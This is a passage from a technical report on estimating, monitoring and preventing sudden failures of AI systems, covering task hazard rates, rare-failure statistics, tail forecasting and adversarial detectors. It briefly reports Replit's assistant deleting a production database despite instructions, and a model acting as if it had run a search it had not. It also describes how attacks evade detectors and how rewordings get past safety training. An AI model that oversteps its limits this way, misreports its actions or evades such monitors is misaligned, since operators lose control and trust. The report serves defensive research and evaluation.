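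Zhao applied it to two public sets of METR's results, covering 170 and 228 tasks. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, most estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In the older set, this was true of all five such models, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault.

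In the newer set, nine of the ten strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard in the basic analysis. But when Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and used only those METR had timed with people, the evidence was no longer clear for any of them. The results therefore undermine the claim that hazards fall, but don't firmly establish that they rise.

To treat the result as a hazard within a task, we also have to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task with the same content, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the method can show a rising hazard even when each task's hazard is constant. We usually can't detect this problem from records of whether an agent finished, no matter how many times it repeats each task.

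### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments with two open models. The models received a starting number and two lists, a and b, and had to calculate

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k. All the results were whole numbers from 0 to 9, so the arithmetic was easy. The first half of each long task was identical to a short task, which let Zhao compare accuracy on exactly the same steps. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight attempts at each length.

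| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Analysis of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
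| Second model | GPT-OSS-20B | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, for example, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Zhao wrote down the main checks before collecting the data but did not register the plans externally. This drop appeared in every experiment, so the prefix assumption fails for this kind of task.

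To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps accounted for a loss of 1.3 points, and the sentence telling the model where to stop offset 3.3 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, longer lists explained about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

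Earlier mistakes can't fully explain the loss. In the replication with recommended settings, Zhao looked at attempts that got the first 18 steps right. Their failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent in the short task and 13.4 percent in the long one. Qwen3-8B also had a smaller loss, of 3.6 points, on separate calculations in which no step used a previous result. The steps became harder because they were part of a longer task, which is neither a shock nor an accumulation of errors.

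The hazard also rose within at least some of the long tasks. If a task's hazard never increased, the chance of completing 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the pilot, the actual chance fell short of that square by 0.495 on average. This comparison uses two points in the same attempts and doesn't need the prefix assumption. GPT-OSS-20B showed a smaller shortfall of 0.132 over 96 steps.

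These results come from two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, and nobody has yet run the same test on leading agents doing real work. Developers of agent benchmarks could run it by building tasks that share their opening steps and recording whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The model's failure rate fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent per block of six steps, about the same as in a short task. Splitting a long job could therefore reduce the risk, if someone checks the intermediate result before the next part begins.

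## How can the risk of a sudden failure be estimated in advance?

When accuracy falls steadily, an operator can extend the trend to predict when it will cross a limit, but a failure caused by an unseen trigger gives no trend to extend. To estimate the risk of such a failure, engineers can measure how long the system has run without failing, track how often unfamiliar situations occur, or provoke failures deliberately and calculate how often they would happen in normal use. All three methods require an assumption about future inputs.

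### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles n independent requests without failing. If its chance of failing on each request is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails on each request independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is about e^(-np), which equals 5 percent when np is about 3. A larger p would make a run without failures even less likely, so after n requests with no failures, engineers take 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about 3 million requests without a failure. If one request fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

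The payments program described earlier pays the wrong account about once in 200,000 invoices. A test on 10,000 invoices would have a 95 percent chance of finding no wrong payments. If it found none, the company could conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 60 times the true rate. A test on 3 million invoices would take two and a half years at 100,000 invoices a month.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines", so a success rate of 99.9 percent has three nines and 99.999 percent has five. By the rule of three, showing that a system has three nines takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Each extra nine takes ten times as many, so five nines takes 300,000.

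The trials must also be independent draws from real use. If the company tests 3,000 invoices a thousand times each, it has 3,000 trials for this purpose, not 3 million. If its checkers notice only half of all wrong payments, the bound doubles to 6/n. When the developer updates the model, the count starts again unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply.

Public lists of incidents cannot replace such a count. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, cannot give the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many incidents go unreported.

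### Testing on yesterday's conversations

Before release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to sample, so OpenAI reuses conversations with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, removed identifying information from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

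Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

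For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming that each would stay the same as the previous model's. But it did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

All these misbehaviours happened often enough to be counted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent.

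### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted a well-known argument about the limits of testing. By the rule of three, an engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the requirement, which would take 1,000 copies of the system about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software often go beyond what anyone can demonstrate.

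Safety standards have not fully resolved how to estimate the risk of sudden failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, but another part acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate very high reliability.

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. Suppose they have inspected its design and seen similar programs work well. They think there is a 90 percent chance that it fails once in 10 million requests, and a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 100,000. They then run 300,000 requests without a failure. A program with the lower rate would do this 97 percent of the time, and one with the higher rate only 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence,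 raises their confidence in the lower rate to 99.4 percent. From the test alone, they could claim only that the rate is below one in 100,000.

But most of that confidence came from the earlier evidence. If the worse possibility had been one failure in a million requests, the same test would have raised their confidence only from 90 to 92 percent.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Trained models seem to be one of the harder cases, because engineers can't check a model's weights against a specification line by line.

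### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer of self-driving cars usually has more than a count of failures. The cars also record the situations they meet, most of them harmless. I. J. Good published a way to use such records in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n observations include N₁ types that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n

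Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 situations, and 20 types of situation appeared only once. The chance that the next situation is of a new type is about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. This is because a record removed from the log at random has a 20 in 100,000 chance of being the only one of its type, and so of being new compared with the remaining records.

The Good-Turing estimate works even if the log has missed nearly all the rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in 10 million observations. A log of 100,000 observations would contain about ten of them, once each. The estimate would be 10/100,000, or one in 10,000, which is almost exactly the combined frequency of the 990 or so situations the log has missed.

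The estimate depends on how finely someone sorts the situations. If "lorry in rain" and "lorry in heavy rain" are separate types, more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. The observations also need to be roughly independent, so a hundred video frames of the same lorry should count as one observation.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and, because a new situation isn't necessarily dangerous, separately by whether they are hazardous. Developers can deal with known hazards directly, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. Sudden failures come mostly from hazardous situations that developers don't know about, and the standard's aim is to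 make this class small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Good-Turing estimates how often new situations occur, whether safe or hazardous. To turn this into a failure rate, a developer also needs to know how often the car fails in new situations. If it fails in one out of ten, the fleet in the example should have a failure of this kind about once in 50,000 situations. The developer could estimate the proportion of new situations that cause failures from how the car handled each situation the first time it appeared.

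### Making rare failures common

Engineers can also fill a test with rare inputs and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the chance of input x in normal use, q(x) its chance in the test, and h(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

estimated failure rate = average over the test inputs of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Suppose the payments company knows that its triggers are invoices listing two account numbers, which make up one invoice in 100,000. It tests 1,000 invoices, 500 of which list two account numbers, and 250 of those 500 cause a wrong payment. Each failure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 200,000, which is the true rate. An ordinary test of 1,000 invoices would probably have found no failures.

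The saving comes from knowing what the triggers look like and how often they occur. If they are ten times as common as the company thinks, its estimate will be ten times too low. The estimate will probably also miss any other kind of trigger.

The company might be able to find the dangerous region automatically. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the details of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of language models' errors. Its method starts with a few tests, shifts towards the inputs that cause errors, and then reweights the results. This is efficient because the errors are concentrated, but it could miss a cluster that the early tests don't reach.

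Language models can also fail occasionally on the same prompt, because they pick words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it chose words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts to 74 percent of the requests.

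To estimate these probabilities with less work, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how probable it was under the original model. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Under the rule of three, 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers would only put an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the probability. The method requires access to the model's weights, and another model has to judge correctly which answers are harmful.

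For vehicles, engineers often use adaptive stress testing. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and tries to cause a collision while keeping the disturbances as probable as possible. It looks for the sequence that maximises

log p(disturbance 1) + log p(disturbance 2) + … + log p(disturbance T)

among all the sequences that end in a collision. Mark Koren and colleagues applied this in 2018 to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The result is a likely way for the car to fail, which is useful for fixing it, but not the total probability of failure. A thousand less likely sequences could together matter more than the one the search found.

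### Raising the stress

Hardware engineers run parts hot to make them fail sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up tests of AI: running more tasks, making the inputs harder, and making the environment harsher, for example with bad weather or failing tools. Running more tasks leaves the failure rate per task unchanged, but the other two methods can change it, so engineers need a formula that links failures under stress to failures in normal use.

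The earlier formula for random noise is one such link. A model that gets 1 percent of noisy images wrong should get about two in a million wrong when the noise is half as strong. A tester could therefore try 1,000 images at the stronger noise, find about ten errors, and calculate the error rate at the weaker noise, where it would take about half a million tests to see one error. But the tester could easily have found seven or 13 errors by chance, so the calculated rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4 in a million, even if the formula were exactly right.

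In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs until it was about 70 percent accurate. They then altered other photographs using two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), and counted the classifier's mistakes. They retrained it on the altered images and repeated the process for about 30 rounds.

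They described the mistakes with reliability-growth models, which software engineers use to predict how many faults remain as testing continues. The expected number of failures found by round t is

ω × [1 − (1 − h(1))^g(1) × (1 − h(2))^g(2) × … × (1 − h(t))^g(t)]

Here ω is the total number of failures that endless testing would reveal, h(t) is the baseline chance of discovering a failure in round t, and g(t) adjusts that chance for conditions such as the strength of the attack. The product is the survival function from the start of this report with these adjustments added. The researchers fitted the models to the first 90 percent of the data and predicted the rest. Models that included the test conditions were more accurate than those that didn't. The tested system's accuracy dropped under attack and recovered with retraining, and a separate regression model tracked both changes well.

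This is useful for judging whether retraining is working, but it gives little information about failures in real use. The last 10 percent of 30 rounds is only three rounds, and the researchers chose both the attacks and their strength, which ranged up to 1. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, attacks at that strength could make a photograph unrecognisable to a person. The formula also assumes that finitely many failures remain, which may not be true if an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

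### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that answers safely may still have come close to answering badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet appeared in a test. They estimated the probability p that each test query would produce a given bad answer, then looked at how the highest p rose as the number of queries, n, increased. It roughly followed

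−log p = C / n^c

where C and c are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If p is this chance, −log p has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 0.2 percent chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1.7 percent chance. A developer who had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

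The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, or a factor of 250. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

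Most of these forecasts used the probability of one exact sentence, because it took little computation. But a model could give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues' sampling method instead estimates the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. However, they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts, which would make the task easier than predicting the risks of entirely new requests.

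Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach the tail in steps. They send random prompts to a model, keep the tenth that produce the longest answers, generate variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. The probability of an extreme answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated a chance of 0.000335 that an answer would reach 20,000 tokens:

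0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have produced about one such answer, too few for a good estimate.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, but the prompts are artificial sequences of tokens chosen with the help of a second model. When the researchers changed that second model, some estimates shifted by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict how often users will see the problem.

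### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Each of these estimates is an average over a set of inputs, so it holds in use only if future inputs come from a similar set.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes about future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | An upper bound on the failure rate | They are independent and as varied as the test inputs |
| Prior evidence and testing | The probability of each possible failure rate | As above, and the earlier evidence applies to the same kind of use |
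| Good-Turing | The chance of a new type of situation | Types keep appearing at the same rates |
| Importance sampling | The failure rate | The analyst knows how common each input will be |
| Raised stress | The failure rate under milder conditions | The formula linking stress to normal use still holds |
| Reliability growth | Failures in later rounds of testing | Later rounds resemble earlier ones, after allowing for recorded conditions |
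| Tail extrapolation | The risk of the worst query among many | Queries come from the same source, only in larger numbers |

An attacker violates all these assumptions. As in the payments example, someone with a working trigger can send it as often as they like, so the failure rate depends on their decisions as well as on the model. Real attackers also adjust their queries in response to the model's answers, but Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to attackers who don't. We would learn almost nothing about what a real attacker could achieve from a million answers to ordinary users without a failure.

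A more meaningful quantity is the effort needed to find a trigger, measured in attempts, computing power, money or skilled people's time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability a, an attacker needs 1/a attempts on average, but someone who varies their attempts may need far fewer. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering a particular request for ways to spread xenophobia. They had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training, and the most effective rewording had a 19 percent chance of getting an answer. Repeating the original wording would take about a million attempts on average to succeed, while sending each rewording ten times would take 250 attempts and have at least an 88 percent chance of success.

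Researchers can also try to forecast which model to use for writing attacks. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one, using small tests to predict which would find the riskier query for the same budget. The forecast was right 63 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 54 percent from always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time.

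When testers find an input that triggers a failure, they know an attacker could find one with at most the same effort. They can't infer a minimum effort from a failed search, because someone with a better idea might succeed quickly. The cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo apparently went unnoticed for years and took heavy computation to find, but a person could then reuse it without a computer. A developer should therefore estimate the effort needed to find a trigger separately from the effort needed to reuse it, which may be close to zero once someone publishes the trigger.

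## Can monitoring catch a sudden failure in time?

Testing before release can miss triggers that nobody thought of, so operators also monitor their systems in use. A drift monitor compares many inputs or outcomes with a baseline, and it can take hours or weeks to raise an alarm because the decline it detects is slow. A monitor for sudden failures has to check a single input, or the system's response to it, before the system acts.

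### Why an average hides a single failure

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests and gets 5 percent of them wrong. The standard error, which is the typical variation in that figure due to chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or about 0.22 percentage points

Over 10,000 requests, a one-point fall in accuracy is more than four times the standard error and will stand out. One disastrous failure lowers the average by only 0.01 points, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Collecting more data doesn't help. One extra error becomes harder to notice as the service grows, because the number of errors typically varies by about 22 in 10,000 requests and by about 218 in a million.

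For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could still have a good average. An operator can count disastrous failures separately, but only after they happen.

### How a drift detector works

Many drift detectors use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. It updates a running total after every observation:

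U(t) = max(0, U(t−1) + X(t) − μ₀ − K)

Here X(t) is 1 if the system got request t wrong and 0 otherwise, and μ₀ is the normal error rate. K is half the smallest increase in that rate the operator wants to detect quickly. The alarm goes off when U passes a limit, H.

If the normal error rate is 5 percent and the operator wants to catch a rise to 10 percent, K is 0.025. Each error, whether trivial or disastrous, then adds 0.925 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.075, so about 12 correct answers cancel one error. At the normal rate there are 19 correct answers per error, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 10 percent there are only nine correct answers per error, so the total climbs by an average of 0.025 per request. With H set to 5, the alarm goes off roughly 200 requests after the rise, by which time the system has made about 20 errors.

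Raising H makes false alarms rarer but real ones slower. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives an approximation for this trade:

average delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / evidence per observation

Evidence of a change is stronger when observations after it look very different from those before it. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of observations between false alarms, so going from one false alarm per 1,000 observations to one per million only doubles the delay.

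Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, applied a CUSUM to an image classifier that told vehicles from animals. They left birds and planes out of its training, monitored it on 3,500 images without birds or planes, and then made half of the images birds or planes. The alarm went off 33 images later. That is fast for a drift monitor, but the classifier had already processed about 16 unfamiliar images. Detection would take longer if new objects appeared only occasionally. The operator also has to choose which kind of change to look for, and only two of the four CUSUM versions they tried detected this change.

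Their method compares each forecast with the true outcome, which may arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that card companies often learn of a fraud days or weeks afterwards, when the customer reports it, and that hospitals may wait months or years for an outcome. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm meant to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5 percent. When correct answers arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With a week's delay, it went off several steps later. With a month's delay, it never went off, but the simulation lasted only 20 steps and the delay took up 18 of them.

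An operator who doesn't have the correct answers to compare with a system's outputs can monitor its inputs instead. Solozobov tested this by adding artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions. The monitor detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the correct answers changed. No monitor that looks only at inputs could have done better, because the inputs in the missed cases had not changed.

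Monitors can also estimate accuracy from the model's outputs on unlabelled inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test sets and found that they worked for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for every complex real-world change. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) runs a CUSUM on such an estimate.

### Checks on a single input

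To stop a sudden failure, an operator needs a system that scores each input and holds back any whose score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. This works when the model is unsure, but the factory's program was 99 percent confident that the cracked part was sound.

A distance check compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. A photograph with an odd reflection may be far from every training example even though the model is confident in its prediction. But some harmless photographs will be just as far away, and an attacker can look for a change that keeps the distance small.

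A monitor can also look for disagreement between two models, or between two ways of classifying the same input. *KoALA* (2025) classifies each image using two different measures. Small changes to many values tend to distort one measure, and large changes to a few values tend to distort the other, so the detector flags an image when the two classifications differ. Two copies of the same model would be useless because they would make the same mistake.

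A check on the output can work without recognising that the input is odd. For example, the payments company could compare the account number on each proposed payment with the supplier's record. Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls, credential requests and external messages through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable. Fixed rules at the checkpoint would block clearly forbidden actions, and a separate monitor would look for steps that are ordinary individually but together don't fit the task. For hazardous tests, they advise checking an action's target and purpose against the agent's permissions, as well as looking for suspicious commands.

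An agent can also rate its own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that these ratings are better calibrated in recent models, so tasks rated at 80 percent succeed closer to 80 percent of the time. But better calibration doesn't necessarily help to identify failures. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and rates every one at 80 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to tell which tasks failed. On the general research tasks in GAIA, agents' ability to separate successes from failures had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

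### Rare triggers and false alarms

If triggers are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 100,000 is a trigger, and a check catches 99 percent of triggers but wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs. In 10 million inputs, the check would catch 99 of the 100 triggers and raise about 100,000 false alarms, roughly 1,000 for each trigger caught.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The payments company handles 100,000 invoices a month, so its staff would review about 1,000 flagged invoices. At two minutes each, that is 33 hours a month to prevent one wrong payment every two months, which could be worthwhile if the payments are large. A self-driving car that ran the same check ten times a second would have 360 false alarms an hour, and it could not brake for all of them.

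A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Holding back only the inputs that both checks flag would still catch 98 percent of triggers, with about ten false alarms for each real trigger caught. In practice, both checks may flag the same odd but harmless inputs, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

An attack makes triggers more common. If an attacker's triggers make up one request in 100, the original check raises only about one false alarm for each true one. But the attacker may find triggers that the check misses, so the detection rate may fall below 99 percent.

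### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar images

Current detectors are much less accurate than the one in this example. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared detection methods in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tested the methods on classifiers for four standard image collections, using unfamiliar images of things outside the categories each classifier had learned. The table gives averages over the four collections for their best method and three older ones. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks unfamiliar images as more suspicious than familiar ones.

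| Check | What it measures | AUROC | Familiar images flagged when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the model's top answer | 0.84 | 48.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest training examples | 0.86 | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the average of each category, adjusted for spread | 0.73 | 63.7% |
| FOLD-R | How sharply the model's scores curve around the image | 0.88 | 40.1% |

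At this setting, even the best check would hold back about 4,000 of the factory's 10,000 photographs a day. The factory could relax the threshold, but would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones. FOLD-R is considerably faster than nearest neighbours, taking about as long as running the classifier normally.

The results also may not apply to the cracked part, which belonged to a category the program was trained to recognize and was unusual only because of the reflection. A model can be right about an unfamiliar image and still fail on one that looks familiar.

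### Attackers who know about the detector

Detecting adversarial inputs is harder, because an attacker can try to fool the model and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and defeated all of them. One method added an extra "adversarial" category to a classifier of handwritten digits and caught 98.5 percent of attacks by attackers unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger on average than those needed to fool the unprotected classifier.

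This still largely holds. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four established kinds of detector and a new one of their own. They first made sure each altered image fooled the classifier, then measured how often the detector accepted it.

| Detector | Attacks accepted, CIFAR-10 | Attacks accepted, SVHN | Attacks accepted, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
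| Energy, a summary of all the model's scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from training data | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| New verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| New verifier, different type of attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The new verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks designed to fool both networks. It flags an image when it assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The training on attacks is essential. In one comparison, the verifier accepted 53.8 percent of attacks with this training and 99.8 percent without it.

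That training used attacks that limit the largest change to any one value. The attacks in the last row of the table instead limit the straight-line length of the whole change, and nearly all of them got past the verifier on two of the three image collections. Even with a 57 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker with two independent attempts would get past the verifier at least once 82 percent of the time. The verifier also wrongly rejected about 5 percent of unaltered images.

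*GraphRectify* (2026) notes that attackers who take a detector into account can often bypass it, even if it seemed reliable before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same weakness in defences for language models. A detector's score against attackers who don't know about it is therefore a poor guide to its security in a public service.

### When there is a warning

Monitoring can catch an attacker who is still searching for a trigger. Someone who can't copy the model may have to send it many slightly different versions of the same input, and a detector that stores past queries can flag the repetition. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that OARS, an attack designed to evade such detectors, still succeeded against the paper's method, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. This kind of detector gives no warning if the attacker finds the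 trigger on another model or reuses a published one, because the first query the model receives is then the attack itself.

When an input isn't adversarial, operators can treat one failure as a warning for every other copy of the system, as Waymo did when it restricted its whole fleet after a single car encountered a flooded road. The system's own confidence estimates are a less dependable warning. The Go program KataGo, for example, sometimes kept predicting a win until just before it lost its stones.

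### How much time there is to act

A car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres a second. If it brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 2.6 seconds and 23 metres. A car that detects deep water 40 metres ahead has just under a second before it must brake. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier takes 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds per image, which would use almost none of that time, though it ran on much smaller images than a car's cameras produce. Waiting for five suspicious images in a row, at ten images a second, would avoid many false alarms but use about half the available time.

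Some faults take longer to recognise than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but the most accurate detector was slow to flag changes in how the craft responded to its controls.

In a chat, the time available to catch a failure depends on whether users see each word as the model produces it. Itkin measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) and the alarm, using 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. With detectors set to one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the fastest caught only 24 percent of hallucinations and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch them. The average hallucination lasted about 11 tokens, so users would often have read all of it before the alarm.

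Even this setting is too sensitive for most services. A typical answer had about 120 tokens, so the detector would raise roughly one false alarm per answer. To limit false alarms to one answer in 100, the rate per token would have to be about one in 10,000, and the detector would then be slower or miss more failures. A service could instead hold back text until the detector has checked it. If the model produces 50 tokens a second, a 12-token delay lasts only about a quarter of a second. A monitor that follows only the user's messages, like the one for conversations under pressure, can raise an alarm before the model replies.

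An agent with tools usually allows the most time for a check, because the software around it can pause before an action until the check is finished. A payment due in 30 days can wait overnight for a person to review it. Pausing before every step would make the agent very slow, so long checks are best reserved for actions that are hard to undo.

Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. A monitor that checked the command before it ran could have stopped it, while one that checked the database could only have reported the loss. The confidence ratings in their experiments would also have come too late, because agents were asked for them only after finishing the task.

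## What prevents or limits sudden failures?

Operators usually handle gradual failure by retraining or replacing a system on a schedule. Replacing an old bearing helps because it has become more likely to fail with age, but a new copy of the factory's classifier would make the same mistake on the cracked part.

Retraining might remove the fault, but only by luck. If one photograph in 10,000 has the odd reflection and the factory retrains on 10,000 newly labelled photographs, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them shows it. One or two examples may also be too few to change the model's answer. If the factory saves money by training on the program's own labels, the cracked part enters the training set as "sound", which reinforces the mistake. Retraining can also create new triggers, because it turns some right answers into wrong ones.

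### Training against attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the loss small after an attacker has altered each example:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack. At each training step, the developer runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current model to find a damaging change to each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues favoured this min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) because it specifies the set of changes a model should resist, whichever method an attacker uses to find them. If the loss were small enough at the true maximum, no allowed change could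 fool the model on those examples.

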